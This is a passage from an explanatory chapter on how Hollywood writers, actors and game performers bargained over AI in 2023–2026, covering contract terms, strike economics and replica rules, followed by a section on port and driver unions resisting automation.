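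The main disputes in 2023 were about streaming. Writers and actors depend on residuals, payments they receive when a show runs again or moves to another outlet, but streaming services paid a residual that did not rise with audience size. Writers also complained that studios hired fewer of them for each series and for fewer weeks. When the writers' talks with the studios broke down on 1 May, the studios' *Statement From the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023) named staffing and the length of employment as the main sticking points. The union wanted at least eight writers on a ten-episode series, which the studios dismissed as a "hiring quota" in *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023).

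The WGA (2023) valued its demands at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. The studios disagreed, valuing the rise in minimum pay alone at about $97 million.

### What the writers first asked for

OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months before the strike. The writers' proposal on AI, a few lines near the end of their list, had three parts. AI could not write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts, outlines and other writing it covers. AI output could not be source material, such as the novel a script is based on. Nobody could use the writers' work to train AI. The studios rejected all of this and offered an annual meeting to discuss new technology.

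The screenwriter John August, who sat on the union's negotiating committee, wrote on his website that "literary material" and "source material" have specific and important meanings in the contract (*My history with AI*, 2023). These terms help determine who gets paid and how much. A writer who rewrites an existing script earns less than one who writes the script from scratch, and may have to share the credit, which affects residuals. A studio could therefore have a chatbot produce a bad first draft and hire a writer to repair it at the lower rate. The Nottingham knitters had made a similar complaint about "cut-ups".

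The studios said they objected because the question was complicated. According to the AMPTP, writers wanted to use AI themselves without changing how the union determined credits, and nobody could copyright material that AI had written. It also said the existing contract already restricted the word "writer" to a person. The two sides were therefore closer on AI than on staffing, where the studios had made no counteroffer. But the studios' promise to hold meetings about AI was easy to portray as a refusal, and Fortune (2023) reported that AI grew from a lesser demand into a rallying cry.

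The actors had more immediate reasons to worry, because studios could already scan a face or imitate a voice. Their union asked for consent and pay whenever a studio used AI to alter a performance substantially or made a digital replica, which is a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors (extras) for half a day's pay and then use their likenesses forever without consent. The AMPTP disputed this, saying its proposal required consent for each new use, including from background actors.

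A later dispute suggests how both sides might have believed what they were saying. When talks failed again in October, Exclaim! reported, the union complained that the studios still wanted actors to give "consent" on their first day of work to a replica's use across an entire franchise. An extra who has to sign such a form to get the job has consented on paper but has little chance to refuse.

### Two strikes at once

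The writers went on strike on 2 May. Actors followed on 14 July, in the first joint strike by the two professions for 63 years, according to FOX 11's *Strike Day 102*. Figures from FilmLA's *No Surprise* (2023), published by the office that issues film permits in Los Angeles, show what stopped. They count days of filming on location, compared with the same months of 2022:

| Type of production | January–March | April–June | July–September |
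|---|---|---|---|
| TV drama | −40% | −64% | −99% |
| TV comedy | +25% | −73% | −99% |
| Feature films | 0% | −19% | −55% |
| Reality TV | −38% | −23% | −23% |

The writers' strike alone shut down most scripted television, which needs new script pages throughout a season. It had much less effect on films, because a studio can shoot a finished script without its writer. Film production fell by more than half only when the actors went on strike too, and most of what remained was small independent work. Some of the independent producers had signed interim agreements with the actors' union, which let them film while the big studios could not.

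The strikes did not cause all of the decline in location filming in Los Angeles. Filming had been falling for almost two years, and TV drama was already down 40% before the strikes began. Reality shows, which neither strike stopped, also had fewer filming days than in 2022. TV dramas still fell from 1,198 days of location filming in the summer of 2022 to 12 a year later. These figures exclude work on certified sound stages.

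Striking actors also refused to promote finished films. Confino (2023) reports in *Hollywood's strikes are bulldozing the economy to the tune of 17,000 jobs* that the release of *Dune: Part Two* was moved to 2024. The strike could therefore cost a film money even after it was made.

The studios could still wait for a long time, because a company that is not filming does not have to pay for sets and crews. In its *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors in early September, Warner Bros. Discovery expected its earnings that year to be $300 million to $500 million lower, or roughly 3% to 5%, mostly because of the strikes. It also raised its forecast for free cash flow, the cash left after spending, to at least $5 billion, partly because of the success of *Barbie* and partly because of the strikes. Most of the damage would come later, when the company had fewer new shows and films to sell.

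Otis College estimated that entertainment workers in greater Los Angeles lost about $1.4 billion in wages between April and September. Many of them were crew members who were not on strike and would get nothing from the settlement. Estimates of the wider damage vary too much to be very useful. Kevin Klowden of the Milken Institute, a think tank, told LAist that $6 billion was conservative, and another economist estimated as much as $10 billion. *Were Hollywood's Strikes Really a $6 Billion Loss?* (2024) reports a UCLA estimate as low as $1.4 billion.

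### How the strikes ended

On 11 August, four weeks after the actors walked out, the studios made the writers a new offer. They promised that writers would "not be disadvantaged" if AI had written part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). In an update to members, the WGA (2023) called the offer "neither nothing, nor nearly enough". The union calculated that its demands would cost Disney 0.088% of annual revenue and Netflix 0.206%.

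The writers reached a deal in late September and ended their strike on September 27, after 148 days. The union estimated that the deal was worth $233 million a year, about two fifths of the way from the studios' May offer to the union's demands. A ten-episode series would need at least five writers, instead of the eight the union had wanted. Writers would earn a bonus of half their usual streaming residual on shows that at least 20% of a service's domestic subscribers watched within 90 days.

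A deal with the writers was of limited use to the studios while the actors were still on strike. Late-night talk shows returned within days, but NPR (2023) reported that other film and television production remained on hold. When the actors' union declared its strike on 13 July, the AMPTP (2023) had admitted that studios "cannot operate without the performers". Each union therefore gained from the other's strike, because the writers had already shut down television production when the actors walked out, and the actors kept most of it from resuming after the writers settled.

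Talks with the actors resumed on 2 October, broke down ten days later and started again on the 24th. Fran Drescher, the president of SAG-AFTRA, called consent and pay for AI copies a "deal breaker", according to Fortune (2023). The strike ended on 9 November, after 118 days. The union valued the contract at more than $1 billion in new pay and benefit funding.

BusinessWorld's *Hollywood strikes sap economy as industry readies for revamp* reports Moody's estimate that the new labour agreements would cost the studios a combined $450 million to $600 million a year. Warner Bros. Discovery alone expected a loss nearly that large in 2023. In terms of the earlier model, D had grown well past the cost of a settlement. The studios could partly bypass the unions by filming abroad, where 69% of Netflix's upcoming original shows were already in production. But Hollywood could not replace its films and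 series with foreign ones in a single season.

### The writers' AI rules

Article 72 of the writers' contract (WGA, 2023) contains their new rules on generative AI, which it defines loosely as software that learns patterns from data and produces content. The definition excludes older visual effects software. Under the contract, neither kind of software can be a writer, because neither is a person, and nothing they produce is literary material.

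If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI script to base her own on, it must disclose that AI produced it. The studio cannot treat the AI script as assigned material when setting her pay, or as source material when the credits are decided. It also cannot use the script to deny her separated rights, which are certain rights that the writer of an original story keeps, such as a share in sequels. Article 72 gives an example in which the writer receives at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus a supplement for having had no assigned material. If the studio then hires somebody else to revise her version, that person gets the usual rewrite fee.

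A studio cannot make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write scripts, but it can require her to use an AI program that checks for plagiarism. A writer needs the studio's permission to use AI. Studios wanted this control partly because AI text in a script might weaken their copyright. If a writer uses AI with permission, her work still counts as literary material and she gets the normal fee.

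These rules are weaker than the original demand. The union had asked that AI not write or rewrite scripts, but Article 72 only prevents a studio from using AI output to reduce a writer's pay and credit. The article does not forbid a studio from filming a script that no person wrote. The new staffing minimums would hinder this on a television series, but films have no such minimum. The duty to disclose is also narrower than the union's own guide suggests. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes it as covering any AI material that a company gives a writer, but under the contract it applies only when the company also tells the writer to use that material as the basis for a script.

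The writers gained least on AI training. Paragraph F states that the law is uncertain and that each side keeps its rights. Writers who have retained certain rights in their work, or the union acting for them, can still claim that using it to train AI infringes those rights, but the paragraph gives them no power to stop a studio from selling access to its scripts. A ban on training was also the demand with the most bearing on AI development, because it would have removed one source of training data. However, it would have bound only the studios, not a laboratory that had found the scripts elsewhere.

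Finally, the companies agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss their current and planned use of AI. This was close to what they had offered in May.

### Copies of actors and invented performers

The actors' contract distinguishes several ways of making a performance by computer. If a studio makes a replica with the actor's participation, usually by scanning her while she is working on a film, it must get her consent and give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. For scenes in that film, it pays her for the days she would have worked if she had acted them in person. To use the replica in another film, the studio must get her consent for that use and pay her separately.

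A studio can also build a replica from existing footage or recordings without hiring the actor. It must still get her consent and negotiate a fee, for which the contract sets no minimum. The contract makes exceptions for uses that free-speech law protects, such as parody and some biographical films.

Background actors must consent to replicas as well. The contract already required studios to hire a minimum number of them each day on union terms, and replicas do not count toward that number. Once a production has met it, digital extras can fill the rest of the crowd. Studios also need actors' approval for digital changes that would substantially alter a performance, but not for ordinary editing.

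The rules are much weaker for a synthetic performer, an AI-generated performer that is not a copy of any one real person. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) explains that a producer has to notify the union and bargain over whether payment or anything else is appropriate, but can go ahead without reaching an agreement. The contract also did not prevent studios from training AI on actors' performances.

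A studio that pays for a replica as if the actor had been on set loses most of what it could have saved on her wages. The musicians' levy of 1944 was too small to have that effect. But the studio may still save on travel, sets and shooting time, and an actor who refuses to be copied is protected only if the studio is willing to hire her anyway.

### One series under both contracts

Imagine that a studio is making *Salt Harbour*, a ten-episode drama for a streaming service, in 2024. It wants to use AI wherever the two contracts allow it:

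| What the studio wants to do | May it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Have a chatbot write the first episode and hire a writer to fix it | Yes | Disclose the AI draft and pay for a complete script |
| Tell the writer to use ChatGPT | No | She may choose to, if the studio agrees |
| Make the season with two writers and a chatbot | No | It needs five writers, unless one person writes every episode |
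| Scan the lead actor and use her replica in storm scenes | With her consent | Pay for the days she would have worked |
| Use the replica again in a spin-off | With her consent to that use | A separate payment |
| Recreate a retired star from old films | With the star's consent, in most cases | A negotiated fee, with no minimum |
| Fill the harbour with copies of extras | With their consent | First hire the required number of real ones |
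| Use an AI-generated innkeeper | Yes | Notify the union and bargain over payment |

The chatbot's draft would save the studio little. In the first days of the writers' strike, the AMPTP said writers earned more than $41,000 for a one-hour script. The studio would have to pay at least the minimum for a story and script even if the chatbot had done half the work. It would do better to hire one writer for all ten episodes and let that writer use AI. The staffing rule exempts one-writer seasons because some shows have only one author, but the exception could matter much more if AI made writers faster.

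If the storm scenes would have taken the lead actor three days, she gets three days' pay for letting the studio generate them. The studio could save most on the innkeeper. If a human actor would have worked eight days in the part, the studio might agree to pay the union something for those days, or it might pay nothing, because the contract requires only notice and bargaining. If the innkeeper unmistakably resembled a particular actor, the replica rules might apply, but the studio could avoid them by choosing a face that nobody recognized.

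### The votes

The writers approved their contract with 99% of the vote, but the actors were less united. Their national board backed the deal with 86% of its vote, and TheWrap reported that nine of the board's 75 members opposed it, largely because of AI. The union's members then approved it by 78.33% to 21.67% on a turnout of 38.15%, so about 30% of eligible members voted yes and 8% voted no. The low turnout makes it hard to tell how the rest felt, but opponents fell far short of defeating the contract.

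Some members had hoped for a ban, but Jacobin's *In SAG-AFTRA Ratification Vote, AI Is the Biggest Source of Contention* (2023) notes that the union never proposed one. Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI, makes a narrower criticism in KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language*. She points out that the writers' and directors' contracts defined their jobs as human ones, and says she had asked for the same in the actors' contract. Such a definition could have stopped a studio from treating an AI character as a performer under the contract. It would not necessarily have kept synthetic performers off the screen, since the writers' definition does not keep AI scripts off it.

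Another member, Cravens, objected to relying on consent. If an actor refuses to let a studio copy her voice, "the job will just go to someone else who says yes", Cravens wrote on Instagram. Hyperallergic's *AI Protections Prove Polarizing Among SAG Members* quotes this alongside the question of why the contract did not forbid studios to make consent a condition of employment. This is a free-rider problem among the actors. All of them might be better off if everyone refused, but an actor who needs work has a strong reason to sign. Unions normally deal with this by setting a minimum for all members, as both contracts do for wages. The actors' contract sets minimum pay for replicas in the original production, but it does not limit how much of herself an actor can agree to have copied.

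Matthew Modine, one of the nine dissenting board members, expected the contract to lead to job losses, especially for background and stunt performers. Barnes, who quotes this prediction in The New York Times, also notes that actors previously had no comparable rights over AI replicas. Both can be true, because consent protects the person a studio wants to copy, and most extras are not worth copying individually. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, called the critics' concerns legitimate but said the contract was the best way to deal with AI "at this time with these companies".

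### Why the rules came before the machine

Both contracts restricted the use of AI without blocking it. The studios could generate scripts, copy actors and create synthetic performers, subject to rules on pay, consent, disclosure and notice. The rules on synthetic performers barely restricted the studios. The streaming bonus and higher wages were not a buyout, since the unions did not allow unrestricted use of AI in return.

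The studios agreed to limit a technology that might one day save them a great deal of money, partly because they were giving up very little in 2023. A chatbot could not write a series that a studio would want to film, and a fully synthetic actor could not carry a scene. In the model, S was small for the three years the contracts would last, and the studios could try to renegotiate if AI improved. They also wanted human writers because they could not copyright an AI script. They were least willing to compromise on training and synthetic performers, which would matter most if the technology became good enough to replace people.

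The unions had leverage because their members were still indispensable, as New York's printers were in 1974 and London's were not in 1986. They had organized decades earlier over wages and were already preparing to fight about streaming, so they could add AI to the demands of a strike that might well have happened without it. Neither strike therefore shows that writers or actors would have gone without pay for months over AI alone. The writers' contract ran only until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June, so the unions had to defend their AI rules in the 2026 contracts, after AI systems had become much better.

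## What became of Hollywood's AI terms, 2024 to 2026

In 2026, in the first renegotiation of the 2023 AI rules, the studios kept them in both the writers' and actors' contracts and accepted some stricter ones. Neither group went on strike. Between the 2023 and 2026 negotiations, video game performers struck over AI for almost eleven months.

### The video game strike

SAG-AFTRA also represents the people who voice video game characters and those who perform the characters' movements while sensors record them. On 26 July 2024 it called a strike against Activision, Electronic Arts, Take-Two and several other game companies. The two sides had settled nearly everything except AI. The companies offered to ask performers for consent and pay them for digital replicas, but the union objected that the offer left out many movement performers. Players cannot recognize the person who performed a monster's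 walk, so a company could have treated that person's work as just data.

AI was almost the only reason the game performers gave up work, which was not clearly true of the 2023 strikers. But the game performers had little leverage, because a big game takes years to make, the strike exempted many games already in production, and a company could recast a part or release a game with some characters silent.

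SAG-AFTRA suspended its video game strike on 11 June 2025, and members approved the new contract with 95% of the vote. Companies must disclose how they plan to use a performer's digital replica and get the performer's consent, which the performer can suspend during a strike. Pay rose by about 15% at once. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* reports that employers' benefit contributions also rose to 17% of pay, with a further increase to 17.5% from October 2026. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told The Ankler that the purpose was to "establish the rules of the road" for later disputes.

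### State laws on copied performers

SAG-AFTRA also lobbied for laws to protect performers outside its contracts. California passed two in September 2024. The first covers contract clauses that let a company use a replica for work the person would otherwise have done. It cancels such a clause if the clause does not describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union contract. The second requires an estate's permission to copy a dead performer. Tennessee had already extended its law on a person's name and likeness to cover the voice. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, with a fine of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

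Unlike the contracts, these laws don't expire after three or four years. But apart from New York's disclosure rule, they only protect real people from being copied. SAG-AFTRA also wants a national right over voice and likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the union's delegates spoke in favour of the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, at the June 2026 convention of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

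### Tilly Norwood

These terms do not prevent a company from creating an artificial actor. In September 2025 Eline van der Velden, a former actor who runs the British company Particle6, presented an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood to the film industry and suggested that talent agents were interested. SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was not an actor and objected that the software had been trained on the work of real performers without their permission or any pay.

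Cerrullo (2026) reports in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* that van der Velden's team went through about 2,000 versions of Norwood. In July 2026 Particle6 announced that Norwood would star in *Misaligned*, a comedy about an AI being that has no childhood of its own but can look into other people's. Human directors, writers and editors are to work on the film. Van der Velden argues in CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* that the project creates work for people in the industry without taking any from actors.

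The film is still in development, and Particle6 now calls Norwood an "awareness project". Norwood has therefore affected bargaining more than casting. The provisions on synthetic performers were the weakest part of the actors' 2023 contract, and the publicity gave the union a well-known example just before it returned to negotiations.

### The writers' contract

The writers settled first. They entered the talks with demands that included stronger protection against AI and had the support of 97% of the membership, according to Davies in *SAG-AFTRA extends contract negotiations as WGA finalizes demands*. They reached a deal with the studios in early April, about a month before the old contract expired. The new contract runs until 1 May 2030, which makes it four years long instead of the usual three, though the studios had wanted five.

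Most of the money went to the union's health plan, whose costs had been rising by 13% a year while the number of writing jobs fell. The WGA calculates that a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year to generate enough contributions to cover the average cost of care. The studios will add about $280 million over the four years. Writers will pay more too, because the yearly limit on their own medical spending will rise from $1,000 to $2,500.

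On AI, the contract keeps the 2023 rules and adds one paragraph. The text published by the WGA (2026) requires a company to notify the union when it licenses scripts for training an AI system. If the union asks, the company must then meet it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The duty applies only when all of the following are true:

- The licence goes to an outside firm that is not affiliated with the studio.
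- The studio receives compensation for it.
- The AI system is public and commercially available.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

A studio that trains its own private system on its scripts therefore has no duty to tell anyone. Studios are already building such systems, a trend the president of the Animation Guild has discussed with The Ankler. The paragraph also gives writers no right to refuse a licence or to be paid for it. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* suggests that the union could negotiate compensation, but the text requires the company only to discuss it. The writers had wanted a ban on training in 2023, but three years later they got only a requirement for notice.

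Disney's agreement with OpenAI, announced in December 2025, shows how narrow the duty to give notice is. Laughing Place's *Disney and OpenAI* describes a three-year licence that would let the public generate videos of more than 200 Disney characters, many of them created by writers. As announced, the agreement prohibited training on Disney's material, so a similar deal under the new contract would require no notice.

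Writers approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38% in favor. Screen Daily reports that 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* reasonably called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

### What counts as "significant additional value"

The actors reached a deal on 2 May. They had been expected to propose what Hollywood called the "Tilly tax", under which a producer using a synthetic performer would pay the union what a human would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that they would not consider it, because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*).

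According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the studios instead accepted terms stating that they "do not intend" to put a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. A studio that wants to use one must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If the union thinks the studio has broken its commitments, it can take the case to an arbitrator and ask for damages. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, and that wait would cost money for a production with a crew and a sound stage booked.

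The contract does not define the phrase, but it requires the studio to show that the synthetic performer adds significant value over both a digital replica and an actor on set. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction" between what synthetic performers and digital replicas can do. If a scene is too dangerous for an actor, the studio could usually use a digital replica of an actor who consents and is paid.

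In 2024, the studio making the imaginary series *Salt Harbour* could have generated the innkeeper after notice and bargaining. Under the 2026 contract, it would also have to explain why a replica of a hired actor would not do, and for an ordinary innkeeper it is hard to think of a reason other than money. It is unclear whether saving money counts, so an arbitrator would have to decide. The test is value to the production, and a lower budget is valuable to the studio, but the studio could argue that it spent the savings on better storm scenes.

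The size of the damages could matter more than the definition. Suppose the synthetic innkeeper saves $10,000 in pay, and the studio thinks it has a 50% chance of losing in arbitration. If damages could never exceed the lost pay, the studio would expect to lose $5,000 and save $10,000, so it would go ahead. To deter it, the damages would have to be more than

saving ÷ chance of losing = $10,000 ÷ 0.5 = $20,000

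The contract allows for this, because damages are not necessarily limited to what a human performer would have earned. But nobody knows yet how much an arbitrator would award. Crabtree-Ireland regards this uncertainty as a deterrent. It probably is one until the studios can estimate from a few rulings what using a synthetic performer would cost them.

The definition of a synthetic performer has some gaps. It covers only a character that gives the clear impression of being a natural performer and that no natural person voices. If the studio paid an actor to voice the innkeeper and generated only the face and body, the rule might not apply. The test also concerns human roles. Crabtree-Ireland gave a character who is synthetic in the story as one possible justification, and Norwood plays such a character in *Misaligned*.

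### Stricter rules for replicas

The actors gained more on replicas than on synthetic performers:

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made without employing the actor | Consent and a fee with no minimum | At least a day's minimum pay, plus residuals where a human would get them |
| Replica that dubs the actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that begin filming from July 2027 |
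| Replicas during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Scanning an actor | Consent | Consent, and the studio must have a business reason |
| Selling a replica to another company | No specific rule | The seller stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer |
| Licensing performances for AI training | No specific rule | Notice and a meeting, as for writers |

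The strike rule stops studios from finishing a season with replicas of striking actors, which would get around the strike much as Murdoch's plant at Wapping did. The scanning rule is weaker than it looks because a studio does not have to volunteer its reason for the scan to the actor.

Members approved the contract with 91.42% of the vote on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 18% of eligible members voted yes and fewer than 2% voted no, compared with 30% and 8% in 2023. Most of the opponents over AI had gone or stopped voting. Minimum pay will rise by 3% a year, after increases of 7%, 4% and 3.5% under the previous contract.

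In AFP's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), Crabtree-Ireland said that the new rule on synthetic performers is "a very strong disincentive", though not quite a prohibition, and that the 2023 strikes had improved relations with the studios. The World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) calls both contracts a "coordinated betrayal by union bureaucracies". A less dramatic explanation is that both sides had reasons to avoid another strike. Members who had found little work since 2023 could not easily go months without pay. The studios had learned how expensive a strike could be, and the contracts took away little that they were using.

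### Has anything changed on set?

There is little public evidence that the AI rules have changed what studios do. The test for synthetic performers took effect only on 1 July 2026, and no arbitration over it appears to have become public. The best-known enforcement case comes from video games. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board after the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader that answered players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's family had agreed to this, but the union alleged that the company had replaced union members' work without bargaining first.

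Writers face smaller problems that rarely reach an arbitrator. The WGA tells members to refuse if a company wants to transcribe their pitch with AI, because a transcript gives the company written material for free. It has also set up a committee to hear from writers who come across AI at work. The committee may catch violations, but the union has not published figures on how common they are.

Some known uses of AI fall outside these rules. Netflix used generative AI to show a building collapsing in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine series released in 2025, and its co-chief executive said this was ten times faster than ordinary visual effects. Neither the writers' nor the actors' contract would have prevented that, even if the series had been made in Los Angeles. Hollywood has begun to write voluntary rules. *Hollywood's Secret AI Plan; Disney's 'Edgy' Tinker Bell Era; DGA v. WGA* (Brower, 2026)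 describes private meetings of executives and creatives led by the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, a film school dean. In August 2026 their group proposed a framework for using AI while people keep creative control.

Employment fell steeply in these years, but AI was probably not the main cause. By the WGA's count, television writing jobs dropped 42% in one season, from 3,138 in 2022–23 to 1,819 in 2023–24. The strike explains part of that drop, but it cannot explain why location filming in Los Angeles fell in each of the next two years. FilmLA counted 24,873 days of filming in 2023 (the year of the strikes), 23,480 in 2024 and 19,694 in 2025.

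Drivers, carpenters and camera crews lost work along with writers and actors, although chatbots can't do their jobs. The decline in work had also begun before the technology was good enough to replace many people. Streaming companies were ordering fewer series, and productions were moving to places with lower costs and larger tax incentives. Techdirt's *writers guild* page reports that the WGA blames "industry contraction" for the job losses and is suing to stop Paramount's $111 billion merger with Warner Bros., which the union expects to reduce output and pay.

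AI could still have taken some work in dubbing, background acting or small voice parts without showing up in these totals. If it did, those jobs should have fallen faster than jobs AI cannot do, such as driving, on the same kinds of production. The available totals do not allow that comparison, so they cannot show whether AI took jobs or whether the 2023 rules saved any.

### Production and training beyond the contracts

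The AI terms now cover more work than they did in 2023. SAG-AFTRA negotiated four-year television animation contracts, which members ratified in October. The contracts expand AI protections, according to Lang's *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (2026). In November the union reached a tentative deal with Netflix, which has had a separate agreement with the actors since 2019. The directors' union won more control over AI-generated footage and an employer-funded training programme, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. Crabtree-Ireland therefore has a reasonable case when he says, in Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026), that collective bargaining has been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI.

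But the contracts cover the big studios, and work can move to other companies. A British company such as Particle6 can make a film with a synthetic star without asking SAG-AFTRA, unless it has signed a contract with the union. Micro-dramas, which are cheap serials made for phone screens, are a more immediate threat. If a major studio starts making them in earnest, the union may ask for talks about pay and conditions. If the talks fail, it can publish recommendations for actors who negotiate on their own, but that puts little pressure on the studio.

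Training data is the other large gap, and the unions have turned to the courts over it. In October 2026 the WGA, SAG-AFTRA and the unions of directors and musicians supported *The New York Times* in its copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. They told the court that developers had used their members' scripts, programmes and music without consent.

Earlier rulings on AI training were mixed. In February 2025 a federal court ruled that a legal research company had no right to train its system on a competitor's copyrighted material. That June, two judges in California largely sided with Anthropic and Meta over training on books, although Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated copies. A ruling for the newspaper would affect developers directly, which no Hollywood contract does, and could make training data more expensive. But it might not help writers,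 because the studios own most film and television scripts and could license them while owing the union only a notice and a meeting.

So far, the contracts have set a standard only for companies that had little immediate use for synthetic actors. The standard will be seriously tested if outsiders can make films that audiences want at a fraction of the cost. The studios would then be in the position of the small Yorkshire masters who gave up their shearing frames while the large mills kept theirs, and would have a strong reason to demand looser rules. They cannot do so through ordinary bargaining until the contracts expire in 2030, but in the meantime they could make more of their programmes abroad or buy them from companies that never signed.

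## Drivers and port workers against automation, 2018 to 2026

Dockworkers and drivers face machines that can already do most of their work, which was not true of the AI systems Hollywood's unions bargained over at the time. Driverless vehicles carry containers around terminals in California, and Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has about 4,000 driverless cars in American cities. Dockworkers can close a port, so they have relied mainly on strikes and contracts. Drivers have much less leverage, because a strike against Uber would send passengers to Waymo. Their unions have therefore asked governments to keep driverless vehicles off the road.

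### Pier 400 and the right to automate

The Pacific dockworkers' union, the ILWU, sold its old work rules in 1960 and made two more deals of this kind in the 2000s. In 2002 the West Coast ports shut down for ten days, until the White House obtained the first Taft–Hartley order in thirty years. The contract that followed let employers replace clipboards with bar-code scanners and GPS trackers. In the 2008 contract, the union accepted "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals" and acknowledged that they would displace longshore workers. In return, it got the work of maintaining and repairing the new equipment. Two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach then automated.

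The Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019) quotes these clauses because the union was trying to stop another project. APM Terminals needed a coastal development permit from the Port of Los Angeles to bring automated equipment to Pier 400, and the union's Local 13 appealed against the permit. The employers called this an "end-run" around the contract and noted that the union had never gone to arbitration to challenge their right to automate. The union would probably have lost, because the arbitrator had already described the 2008 contract as an exchange of automation for repair work.

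The appeal failed, and APM Terminals went on to use driverless carriers at Pier 400. Local 13 could easily have closed the terminal, but its contract prohibited interference with labour-saving devices. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025), that clause is still in force and the arbitrator has upheld it.

The employers also argued that automation makes ports more productive and so creates jobs. They reported that between 2002 and 2018 longshore jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach rose by more than 60% and total wages by more than 107%, while average annual pay rose by 59%, to $171,110. These figures cannot all describe the same workers, because 60% more jobs at 59% more pay would have raised total wages by about 154%. They are also weak evidence that automation creates jobs, because only two terminals had automated and growing trade could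 explain the extra jobs at the others. Fortune (2024) reported that driverless vehicles eliminated hundreds of jobs at California's ports, though total jobs could still have risen.

None of the employers' figures compares how many containers an automated terminal moves per hour with how many a similar terminal run by people moves. An automated terminal could be slower and still make more money if it saved more in wages than the equipment cost. Showing that automated terminals are more productive therefore requires better evidence than the employers gave the port.

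### The strike of October 2024

The ILA, the dockworkers' union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, had kept more control over automation. Its 2018 contract prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment, as S&P Global (2023) noted when the union began preparing to bargain for 45,000 dockworkers. Employers could introduce semi-automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and worker protections.

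The contract expired on 30 September 2024, and the dockworkers struck the next day. President Biden had promised not to use the Taft–Hartley Act, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, and he kept the promise despite protests from business groups. This kept D high in the earlier model and helped the union, because employers could not count on a court order to reopen the ports.

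The strike lasted three days and ended with an agreement on wages. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* puts the raise at 62% over the life of the contract. The two sides had not settled automation, so they extended the old contract to allow more time for talks, until 15 January 2025, when the union could strike again.

Talks broke down in mid-November over rail-mounted gantry cranes (RMGs), which stack containers in the terminal yard. The employers wanted more of these cranes, semi-automated. In an essay quoted by Recycling Today, Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, objected that "95 percent of the work performed by RMGs is fully automated". He said the employers' purpose was to eliminate jobs and had nothing to do with productivity. In December President-elect Trump publicly took the union's side, and Daggett credited Trump's support with helping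 to secure a deal in January. *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos* (Schuler, 2025) reported that members ratified it by nearly 99%.

The new contract runs until 30 September 2030. Its rules on equipment are very different from those on the Pacific coast:

| Subject | Atlantic and Gulf coasts | Pacific coast |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Fully automated equipment | Prohibited | Allowed |
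| Semi-automated cranes | Allowed once both sides agree on staffing and protections | Allowed |
| Advance notice | Employers consult the union before buying equipment or software | Employers make "every effort" to discuss major changes |
| What workers get | Guaranteed jobs where employers partly automate | Maintenance and repair of the machines |

The ban on full automation carried over from the 2018 contract. The *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025), published by the employers' group USMX, keeps the 2018 terms in force except where it changes them. The union's main gains on technology were the guaranteed jobs and earlier consultation. Supply Chain Dive reports that the consultation covers software and hardware as well as machinery. The union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation. The Maritime Executive contrasts the union's claim of "full protections against automation"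 with news reports of a compromise that lets operators use new technology as long as it does not eliminate jobs.

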